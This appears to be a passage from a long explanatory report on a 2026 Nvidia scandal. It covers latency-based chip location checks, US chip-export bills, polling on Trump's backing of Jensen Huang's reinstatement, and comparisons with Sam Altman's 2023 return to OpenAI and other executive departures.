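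A chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server by fibre. It could not pass for one in a nearby Malaysian data centre, which answers in one millisecond. A relay in Malaysia wouldn't help, because the challenge would still have to travel to Shanghai and back.

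A slow reply proves much less, because the cable may take a roundabout route, the network may be busy, or the chip may need several milliseconds to produce its signature. The servers therefore have to be close to the chips, and even then the result is approximate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, but easily good enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China.

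Fleet Intelligence uses the same basic methods. It infers a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, without GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia describes a small program on the host computer that sends data to a cloud service, and a cryptographic check of the GPU.

The check is more secure if the signature and the timing belong to one exchange, because a cheat would then have to extract the secret key from the chip. With that key, a cheap device in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. If the host computer reports the delay separately, the owner may only need to alter the software, which is much easier.

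### Boxes and remote users

A chip can't respond to a challenge while it is still in its box, often for weeks or months, or if a smuggler runs it on a network with no outside connection. So the software can catch these chips only if Nvidia treats a missing response as a warning sign. For instance, Nvidia could require every chip to respond within 60 days of delivery and send inspectors to look for those that hadn't. It hasn't announced such a deadline.

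Remote use is a more basic problem. If an engineer in Shenzhen rents a server in Malaysia, the chip answers every challenge in under a millisecond and correctly passes the location check. Fleet Intelligence also collects power and temperature data, which might show that the chip is busy but wouldn't show who is paying for the work.

Identifying the user requires different evidence, such as identity documents, ownership records and payment records. The cloud company has to collect it, and a Chinese customer could hide behind a shell company in another country.

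The Commerce Department issued rules in November to close this gap. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Nvidia says it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide and wants Congress to give them a firm basis in statute, which would make them harder to challenge in court.

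### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require AI chips sold abroad to have a way of detecting diversion. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Its House sponsors include Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

Huizenga offered a detailed version for the House defence bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give Commerce 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put the requirement into force. If Trump signed that text in December 2026, the checks would have to begin by December 2027. Commerce would then review whether stronger checks were needed, and might not require them until about 2030.

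The bill doesn't necessarily require tracking, although people often call it a chip-tracking bill. Commerce could choose timed location checks, periodic inspections, or statements from a trusted American company that it still controls the chips. Commerce could also vary the requirements by region and buyer.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises a good objection to the inspections, though she disclaims any legal expertise. The act calls for "periodic" audits, and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Commerce could fix this by requiring visits at random times.

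The June text also deals less with remote users than with smuggling. Commerce would have to study ways to verify whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion to a forbidden destination. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's "current end-user", which might help if it applied the term to people who rent chips.

### The AI Overwatch Act

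The AI Overwatch Act would block some chip sales that the government might otherwise allow. It would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The H200, a generation older, is already available to Chinese buyers case by case.

Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Senate bill with Elizabeth Warren on 30 April 2026. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a tougher China policy, lists Cotton, Pete Ricketts and two more Democrats as original cosponsors. The group supports the bill because it would give Congress more oversight of chip sales.

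The ban would change little at first, since the government already keeps Blackwell chips out of China. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as writing Trump's own restrictions into law. But Trump could then no longer lift them in a trade deal or after a conversation with Huang.

### Did the scandal help the bills?

Both bills were well advanced before anyone outside government knew about the affair. By July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of them, and Senate negotiators planned to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. A third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict China's access to chip-making equipment.

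The provisions also had powerful opponents. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften them.

The scandal probably weakened that opposition. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that by 24 November many Republicans were signalling support for tighter controls. Six days later Nvidia said it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips could go to countries of concern and in what quantities. This was a striking change of tone for a company that had been lobbying against both bills, though Nvidia did not endorse either one.

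Tim Scott first signalled his support on 3 December, the day Huang testified, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, wrote that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. Banks later said that the hearing had "made the case" for passing the legislation, as quoted in Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks wanted the legislation passed, so he had a reason to say this, but the timing of Scott's endorsement supports his claim.

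Neither bill was law by 6 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a much better chance as part of one than alone.

### Should the checks be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory checks is that a voluntary system misses the customers who have something to hide. Nvidia also has a financial reason not to investigate closely, because it makes money on chips that are later diverted. If Nvidia alone imposed strict checks, some buyers might move to AMD, whereas a legal requirement would bind both companies.

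Nvidia seems to think the technology works. MIT Technology Review reported, according to Newsroom America, that the company privately told Foster the tracking requirements in his bill were technically doable, although the industry opposed the bill.

The software is free for customers, and the June text doesn't direct Commerce to require changes to hardware. Delay is a more realistic concern. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia already faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the licence rules. He would happily use Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. Under the June text, Commerce could also recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the checks.

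Foreign customers may fear that a chip which reports its location to America could also be shut down remotely. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which the company denied. The program that runs on customers' computers is open source, so they can at least inspect that part of the system. By its own terms, the June text doesn't direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", but it doesn't forbid one either, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. An explicit ban on kill switches would reassure customers more.

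Any program on thousands of valuable computers could also contain a flaw that hackers exploit. A tool that only answers challenges is less dangerous than one that can shut a chip down. The June text would make Commerce consider security risks before requiring anything stronger. Customers who keep their machines offline for security could have them inspected instead.

The objection about lost sales is harder to answer because nobody knows how many honest buyers would leave. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that the provisions would harm the American AI chip industry. Some buyers might prefer Chinese chips without the checks, but those chips are generally less capable, and a quick software check seems a small inconvenience in exchange for better ones. If the requirement put American companies at an undue disadvantage,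 Commerce could also waive it after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. Some of the lost sales would be to smugglers, which the law is meant to stop.

### Would they have stopped the suspected Megaspeed route?

Megaspeed denies diverting chips. The measures would affect the two suspected routes, smuggling and remote rental, differently:

| Measure | Chips shipped on to China | Chips rented to a Chinese user |
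|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Could detect them, if Nvidia follows up on silent chips | Can't detect the user |
| Site visits | Could detect them, if inspectors can open every box | Little help without customer records |
| Commerce's licence rules | Could block a suspicious sale, but don't locate chips afterwards | Aimed at this problem |
| Chip Security Act | Depends on which checks Commerce chooses | No required check on users in the June text |
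| AI Overwatch Act | Adds a legal ban, but the ban detects nothing | A ban on sales doesn't stop rentals |

Fleet Intelligence would have helped most with counting chips, since the figure Nvidia gave US officials was reportedly 50,000 too low. If registration had been mandatory for every chip, Nvidia could have checked the serial numbers of the chips server makers shipped against those registering from Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia would then have had a list of missing chips to look for, and Megaspeed would have had a quick way to prove its innocence.

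Under the licence rules that now cover Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, where Megaspeed operated, Commerce could have asked who owned the company and who its customers were before the chips left. This check works only if officials are willing to refuse licences. Megaspeed was still importing Nvidia's chips the year after Commerce began to investigate it.

Nvidia's internal changes matter for the same reason. Without any new technology, a compliance officer with the power to hold shipments might have stopped sales to Megaspeed months before Nvidia's June 2025 ban.

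## What has backing Huang cost Trump politically?

Most Americans with an opinion disliked Trump's part in Huang's return, and it put him at odds with several senior Republicans in Congress. It is much harder to tell whether his involvement lowered his approval rating, which had already reached a record low. The midterm elections were almost three weeks before the reinstatement, so voters can't punish Republicans for it in a national election until 2028.

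### Polls on the reinstatement

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,633 US citizens for The Economist between 27 and 30 November. It found that 19% approved of Trump's involvement and 60% disapproved. Respondents were about twice as likely to call the reinstatement a bad idea as a good one (YouGov, *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was*, 2026).

Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal*, a survey of likely voters, found a less lopsided result, but more people still opposed the administration's intervention than supported it. In mid-November, before Trump stepped in, 54% of Americans already thought the affair with Alice Huang had compromised national security, according to YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026).

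| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Favourable to Huang or Trump | Unfavourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 13–16 Nov | Americans | Whether the affair compromised national security | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| YouGov, 27–30 Nov | 1,633 US citizens | Trump's involvement in the reinstatement | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 30 Nov–1 Dec | 1,121 likely voters | Whether the administration was justified in pushing for it | 32% | 48% | 21% |

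The wording doesn't easily explain the gap between the two later polls. Rasmussen's result was more favourable to Trump, even though its published summary of the question mentions an affair with "a woman accused of being a spy", which should have reduced support. The samples probably matter more, since likely voters differ from citizens in general. Rasmussen's polls have also often been more favourable to Republicans than other companies' polls.

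YouGov's 60% should also be read with some caution, because many people disapprove of anything with Trump's name on it. In August, 62% disapproved of his performance as president. The 19% support for his involvement with Nvidia is more revealing, since about a third of Americans approved of his performance that month. If 33% still did in late November, at least 14% of Americans approved of Trump but didn't say they approved of his involvement. That is about two in five of his supporters, though some were probably unsure rather than opposed.

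Rasmussen sells its detailed breakdowns to subscribers. A breakdown by party would be a better test than this calculation, because the most important figure for Trump is how many Republicans actively disapproved.

### Trump's approval was already falling

Trump's ratings were worsening months before anyone outside government knew about the affair. In June 2026, 36% of Americans approved of his performance and 58% disapproved, according to YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*. By August, YouGov's *Trump's job approval, immigration and assimilation, vaccines, and more* (2026) reported 33% and 62%, the worst figures of either of his terms.

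Trump's net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, then hit another low in YouGov's poll of 20–23 November (*Trump approval, summit in China, outages, measles, Grand Theft Auto, Thanksgiving*, 2026). The poll closed on the day Nvidia announced Huang's return, so most respondents had probably answered before the news. Trump had been defending Huang in public since 31 October, which may have hurt him a little, but his party had also just lost the midterms and share prices were falling sharply.

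Even the next few polls will struggle to isolate the effect of one decision. In a random sample of 1,600 people, of whom 33% approve and 62% disapprove, the standard error of net approval is:

√[(0.33 + 0.62 − 0.29²) ÷ 1,600] ≈ 2.3 percentage points

Comparing two such polls raises the standard error to about 3.3 points, so net approval would have to change by about 6.5 points for the change to be statistically significant at the 95% level. If Huang's return lowered Trump's net approval by two points, one poll before and one after would probably not be enough to detect the drop. Averaging four polls before and four after would reduce the threshold to a little over three points, but would also leave more time for other news to affect his approval.

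It would be better to look at Trump's ratings on the subjects the affair should affect most. If his rating on national security fell after 23 November while his ratings on health care and immigration held steady, his backing of Huang would be a plausible cause. Comparing people who had followed the story with people who hadn't would also help, although people who follow political news differ from others in other ways too.

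Republicans in Congress show no obvious damage so far. Their net favourability was −27 in late November, almost the same as in July, according to YouGov's *Congressional Democrats are becoming less unpopular* (2026). The rating of Democrats in Congress rose from −26 to −10 over the same period, mainly because Democrats and independents liked them more. Most of that period came before Huang's return, so the scandal can't be credited with the improvement.

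### The split among Republicans

Trump's Republican critics mostly object that he was too lenient on a possible threat from China. Mark Alford, a congressman from Missouri, told CNN on 27 November that he would have liked answers to the questions about Huang first. He warned that the decision would "come back to bite us in the butt", according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmaker warns Trump's high-stakes rescue will 'come back to bite us'* (2026). Raw Story, which is usually hostile to Trump, summarised his complaint as profits coming before national security.

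*Republicans Break With Trump Over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Williams, 2026) describes the two House chairmen who questioned Huang on 1 December, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, as breaking with the president. Their criticism matters more than an ordinary member's because chairmen control hearings and can shape legislation. But they mainly criticised Huang's credibility and judgement. A Republican can say that Huang misled Congress without accusing Trump of doing a favour for a rich friend, a charge that Democrats have pressed much harder.

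Trump could lose some control over chip policy because of the disagreement. On 1 December he said of Huang, "we have to let him get back to business", and played down limits on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). Two days later the Republican senator Tim Scott backed adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, which could take the decision on Blackwell sales away from Trump. But the controls were well advanced before the scandal, so Huang's return can explain only part of any such loss.

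Trump defends his support by saying the country can't do without Huang. *Thomas Massie and Donald Trump find common ground on Jensen Huang scandal* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Trump's post of 3 December, which called Huang the "Babe Ruth" of the chip industry and warned of a "complete market collapse" if Nvidia suffered further. Trump also refused to be another Herbert Hoover, who was president during the crash of 1929.

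In the same post, Trump said Congress's investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and should end if it found nothing important. Ten days earlier he had told CNBC that a government investigation had already "exonerated" Huang. The new position was a small concession, though Congress was investigating whether or not he approved.

Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, also thinks the scandal is overblown. His support is interesting because he has often fought with Trump and is leaving Congress after losing a primary to an opponent Trump backed. He has little reason to flatter the president. But he reached the same conclusion from nearly opposite premises:

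| Question | Trump | Massie |
|---|---|---|
| How important are AI chips? | Perhaps the most important weapon in the world | AI is knowledge, "more like fire or math" |
| Can America stay ahead of China? | Yes, and it must | China will develop AI as good as America's anyway |
| Why leave Huang alone? | Nvidia needs him in order to dominate | The worry about China getting chips is "all about nothing" |

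Trump and Massie can take the same side on Huang, but neither can use the other's argument. If Massie is right that China will catch up whatever America does, keeping Huang can't secure the lasting lead Trump wants. And if Trump is right that chips are weapons, he has a strong reason to worry about smuggling.

Massie also fears that the government will use the scandal to restrict Americans' own access to AI. "It's about keeping it from you," he said. In TMZ's *Rep. Thomas Massie Scoffs at NVIDIA Scandal* (2026), he pointed out that some of the technology is sold at the electronics chain Best Buy. Best Buy sells Nvidia's gaming cards, and US rules keep the most powerful ones out of China. But the Megaspeed investigation concerns data-centre chips that cost about $34,000 each.

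### The ballroom gift and the Mar-a-Lago dinner

An official has a conflict of interest when a personal stake could affect a public decision, even if it doesn't. By that ordinary definition, Trump had a conflict because he owned Nvidia shares worth millions of dollars. A claim that Huang or Nvidia bought his help is much more serious and needs more evidence.

That more serious claim rests mainly on the $25 million ballroom gift and the $1 million Mar-a-Lago dinner that Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing. AP reports that Huang gave the ballroom money, but *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Nvidia did. The company's payment records could quickly settle who paid.

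The Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks told reporters that Huang also said in closed testimony that the administration had asked for the ballroom donation (The Asian Age, *US Lawmaker*, 2026). Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) dates the request to October 2025, before Trump's decision on the H200, and reports that Nvidia asked not to be named. Rashid's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops Bombshell About His Ballroom Donation* (2026) also focuses on the timing.

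A request from the White House makes the gift look less like Huang's attempt to buy influence and more like pressure on a company that was waiting for a decision, though Nvidia might have felt unable to refuse and also hoped to benefit. The wish for anonymity is also ambiguous, because a company might want to hide a favour or just avoid an argument over the ballroom.

The $25 million gift was small for Nvidia, which earned that much revenue in about an hour at its October 2025 sales rate. Access to the Chinese market was worth far more. Nvidia could have risked the money in the hope of getting something back, or given it without expecting anything specific.

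Other facts count against the idea that Huang simply bought Trump's favour. Trump still bargained hard for a share of the H200 sales, and he said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. If the dinner was the one Huang attended in April 2025, it took place only days before the government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, a requirement that cost the company billions of dollars. The administration changed course that July, so critics can still argue that Huang's access eventually helped him.

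The White House denies any conflict of interest, but its detailed reply covers only the outside management of Trump's shares, not the ballroom. Gioino reported that a Trump Organization spokesperson told CNBC the share arrangement is meant to "avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest".

### What would show a link

Federal bribery law bars officials from corruptly seeking or accepting a benefit in return for an official act. The benefit can go to someone else, so a gift to a building project could count. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court limited official acts to decisions or actions on formal government business, including pressuring another official to take such an action, and held that arranging a meeting isn't enough.

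The ballroom gift fits a bribery theory about H200 exports much better than one about Huang's job, because approving chip exports is clearly formal government business and telephoning a private company's directors probably isn't. The gift also came about 13 months before the reinstatement. Trump could still have been grateful for it, but helping Huang out of gratitude is different from agreeing to help him in return for the gift.

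The most useful evidence would be:

- **Messages about the donation.** A White House request that mentioned chip licences would be powerful evidence of a link.
- **The Commerce Department's advice on the H200.** If officials had recommended approval before anyone asked for money, the gift would probably be irrelevant. If they opposed the sales until Trump overruled them, investigators would want to know why.
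- **The treatment of other companies.** A pattern of refusals for companies that declined to give would matter much more than one approval for a company that gave.
- **Communications from November 2026.** Any promise of further gifts around the time Trump lobbied the board would connect money to the reinstatement directly.

Huang routinely deletes texts, so the White House's copies could be important. Federal law requires the White House to preserve presidential records. The new Congress can ask for them, but a president can fight such requests in court for a long time.

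### What Trump may have gained

Trump's most visible gain was the jump in share prices on 23 November, but a YouGov poll that began four days later found only 19% approval for his involvement. Voters also rarely reward a president for a crash that didn't happen, because they may not believe it was coming.

The gratitude of technology leaders could last longer. CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026) reports that prominent industry figures applauded the decision. They can fund campaigns, announce American investments and support Trump's policies. However, several of Huang's most active allies, including Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk, had already supported Trump, so he may have gained little new support. Trump also can't run for president again, so any campaign money would mostly help other Republicans.

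Trump's intervention has left him with more to lose than to gain from the remaining inquiries. If they clear Huang, the story will probably fade and Trump will get modest credit for keeping a successful executive in his job. If investigators find that Huang knowingly helped chips reach China, opponents can replay Trump's claim that Huang "did nothing wrong" in campaign advertisements until 2028.

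## How does this compare with Sam Altman's return to OpenAI?

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired their chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. As at Nvidia, the directors complained about a founder's candour and brought him back before a full investigation. But at OpenAI nearly all the employees had threatened to leave for jobs already available to them, no president is known to have intervened, and three of the four directors who fired Altman gave up their seats.

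### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, and the charity's directors governed both. On Friday 17 November 2023 they announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI (2023) gave no examples. The directors also removed another co-founder, Greg Brockman, as chairman. They wanted him to stay as an employee, but he left with Altman.

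The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). He confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Newsday (2026) reported. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to honesty and resistance to oversight. Altman told the same jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

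They were testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-making company. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. Whether Altman had misled his directors was not the legal question in the case.

OpenAI's directors lost control of the company over a weekend. Mira Murati, the technology chief they had appointed as interim chief executive, pushed for Altman's return. On 19 November 2023 they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence against Altman.

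By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the whole board to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported that Sutskever had signed too, three days after the board he sat on fired Altman.

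Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made the threat credible. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, The American Bazaar reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had feared a mass departure. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His promise of a job for anyone who wanted to leave forced the board to act, according to Fortune (2023).

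On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on the board, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left it. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat.

Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that the old directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their powers. But they also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

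### OpenAI and Nvidia side by side

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How he left | The board dismissed him | He resigned and the board accepted |
| Stated reason | Not "consistently candid" | None at first, then a breach of the code of conduct and a "lack of candor" |
| Time away | About 5 days | 11 days |
| Who pressed for his return | Staff and Microsoft | Trump, Vance, investors and some staff |
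| Their leverage | Nearly all the staff could move to Microsoft | A falling share price and the government's power over exports |
| The directors' duty | To the charity's mission | To the company and its stockholders |
| Directors who left | Three of the four who dismissed him | None by 6 December |
| Outside investigation | Began after his return | Began before he resigned, unfinished when he returned |
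| His seat on the board | Restored after the investigation | Restored at once |

OpenAI's directors were in a better legal position to hold out than Nvidia's. The independent directors owned no shares, and their duty was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, even if investors lost money. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she didn't resign and the company collapsed. According to Fortune (2023), she replied that the mission came first.

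Nvidia's directors could not give that answer. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, said their job was to create long-term value for shareholders, and he took the jump in the share price as a sign that they had done so. Kahn (2026) quotes him in *Incompetent or pragmatic?* as one of several experts who disagreed about the decision.

Yet OpenAI's board gave in sooner than Nvidia's. Their duty to the mission allowed OpenAI's directors to let the business fail, but they couldn't make anyone stay. If the researchers had all moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same technology for an ordinary company, outside the charity's control. So even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in.

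Nvidia's staff had much less leverage than OpenAI's. At OpenAI 97% of employees signed, compared with perhaps a quarter at Nvidia. No company offered to hire everyone at Nvidia, and few could have absorbed some 40,000 people. But OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so its directors didn't have to watch the company lose value every day.

The president's role is the biggest difference. Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff, but it couldn't prosecute the company or stop it from selling its products abroad. Trump's administration could do both to Nvidia. Microsoft also had an obvious commercial interest in the result, whereas Trump could say that he spoke for the country.

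### Wanting him back and believing him

Some of the people who wanted Altman back had serious complaints about him. Murati campaigned for his return, but she testified in 2026 that he had at times deceived her and others. She described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever wrote the memo accusing Altman of lying, then signed the letter demanding his return.

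Neither was necessarily being inconsistent, because an employee can distrust a chief executive and still think the company will collapse without him. Nvidia's directors could have reasoned the same way, so their unanimous vote is weak evidence that Huang had been honest with them. It is stronger evidence that they thought Nvidia was better off with him.

When asked in mid-November 2026 whether Huang should return, Altman replied that he didn't know enough to say, according to *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026).

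### The directors who left and the directors who stayed

Taylor and Summers had taken no part in firing Altman, so they could judge the dismissal somewhat independently. But they got their seats through the deal that brought him back, and lawyers at the 2026 trial showed jurors texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors.

At Nvidia, the same directors who let Huang go reinstated him. The Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld told CNBC, "This board should completely resign" (quoted in Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*). At the start of December, Semafor reported that Nvidia was considering replacing some directors and enlarging the board, but a person familiar with the directors' thinking told CNBC that they planned no complete overhaul.

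New directors would not necessarily supervise Huang more strictly. At OpenAI, the resignations removed most of the people who had been willing to dismiss Altman. A new Nvidia board could be easier on Huang than the present one if he has a large say in choosing it, or much tougher if stockholders choose it without him.

When Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, the company kept him off the board until WilmerHale had finished its review, a precaution Nvidia's directors could easily have copied. The review took three months. Nvidia's outside lawyers started on 10 November 2026, so at the same speed they would finish around 9 February 2027. They probably have a harder job, because important witnesses are abroad and some of the evidence is classified.

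### Can a board remove a founder?

The two cases seem to show that directors can't remove a founder on whom an AI company depends. Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, put it more mildly, telling Kahn that Nvidia showed how hard it is for a board to hold its position when a company is built around one person.

Taken literally, the stronger claim is false, because OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman and Nvidia's board did let Huang resign. Both boards had the legal power to stand by their decisions but found the consequences too damaging. To hold, the claim would have to be that the consequences are always too damaging when the founder matters enough, which is hard to test unless someone can say in advance how much a founder matters.

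Both boards were also badly prepared. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors gave important partners no warning and didn't expect Altman's removal to destabilise the company. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them about why they had removed him. Nvidia's directors had no succession plan. A board that had recruited a strong successor, briefed its largest investors and finished its investigation before acting might have held out in either case, so the two cases don't show what a prepared board could do.

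Founders have also lost their jobs permanently or for years. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors recall in Tian that Apple forced out Steve Jobs in 1985 and took him back only in 1997, by which time they think he had learned how to lead. Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, resigned in March 2024, months after an investor called for him to leave. He said he was leaving to work on decentralised AI, and he has not returned.

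Uber is the closest counterexample, though it wasn't primarily an AI company. Travis Kalanick, who later lobbied for Huang, resigned as its chief executive in June 2017 after five large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition to bring him back, but the board hired Dara Khosrowshahi two months later and Kalanick never got the job back.

Uber's big investors wanted its founder out, while OpenAI's largest investor backed Altman and several prominent investors lobbied for Huang. A founder's hold on a company may therefore depend less on how much the staff admire him than on whether investors think they would lose money without him.

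### Two executives who did not come back

Brian Krzanich resigned as Intel's chief executive in June 2018 after investigators confirmed that his past consensual relationship with an employee had broken the company's rules for managers. He had worked at Intel since 1982 but was not a founder. Bob Swan, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and got the job permanently seven months later.

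Nestlé, the Swiss food company, dismissed Laurent Freixe on 1 September 2025, a year after he became chief executive. An investigation had found an undisclosed romantic relationship between him and a direct subordinate. The chair and the lead independent director oversaw the investigation with outside lawyers. Nestlé named Philipp Navratil, who ran its Nespresso coffee business, as the permanent replacement the same day.

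Both boards had confirmed the breach before the executive left, and both had someone who could take over. Nvidia's board, by contrast, had only an interim chief and an unfinished investigation when Huang resigned.

### Misconduct, performance or replaceability?

| Executive | Founder | Business at the time | Replacement | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Growing fast | Two interim chiefs in three days | Yes |
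| Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | Yes | Record revenue | Finance chief, temporarily | Yes |
| Krzanich, Intel, 2018 | No | Strong sales, but late with new chips | Finance chief, later made permanent | No |
| Freixe, Nestlé, 2025 | No | Weak growth and a falling share price | Permanent successor the same day | No |
| Mark Hurd, Hewlett-Packard, 2010 | No | Strong | Finance chief, then an outsider | No |

The seriousness of the misconduct doesn't explain who returned, since Krzanich didn't and his breach was milder than Huang's. Krzanich's relationship was in the past, and Intel didn't accuse him of hiding a conflict of interest with a customer, whereas Huang has admitted not telling his board about Alice Huang.

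Performance explains a little more. Nestlé's shares had fallen during Freixe's year in charge, so investors had no strong financial reason to want him back. But Hewlett-Packard had done well under Hurd. Its shares fell about 8% on the first trading day after he left, and the board still didn't reverse its decision.

The explanation that fits best is that Huang and Altman were hard to replace, since both were founders and neither board had a settled successor. But the argument is circular if the only evidence that Huang was irreplaceable is that his board failed to replace him. A fair test needs evidence from before the outcome. One possible measure is how far the share price fell on the day each chief executive left. Nvidia's fell only 4.3%, about half as much as Hewlett-Packard's, which would make Hurd harder to replace than Huang, although Nvidia's shares had already dropped on news of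 the scandal.

These cases can prove little about whether founders are more likely to return. There are seven executives if we add Harry Stonecipher of Boeing and Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's, who also lost their jobs over relationships, to the five in the table. Two of the seven returned, and they were the only two founders. Seven executives form 21 possible pairs, so if the two returns had fallen at random, the chance of getting exactly the two founders would be 1 in 21, or about 5%.

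This calculation is decent evidence that founders are special, but it supports an explanation based on AI equally well, because Altman and Huang are also the only two of the seven who ran AI companies. Adding Kalanick, a founder who did not return, more than doubles the chance, to 3 in 28, or about 11%. All eight are also famous examples chosen by people who already knew how they ended.

A better study would list every chief executive of a large company who left over conduct in, say, the past 20 years. The researcher would record whether each was a founder and whether the board had a successor ready, and only then check who returned. The most informative cases would be founders of thriving companies whose boards had a successor ready. The share of those founders who came back would show whether a succession plan is enough to protect a board.
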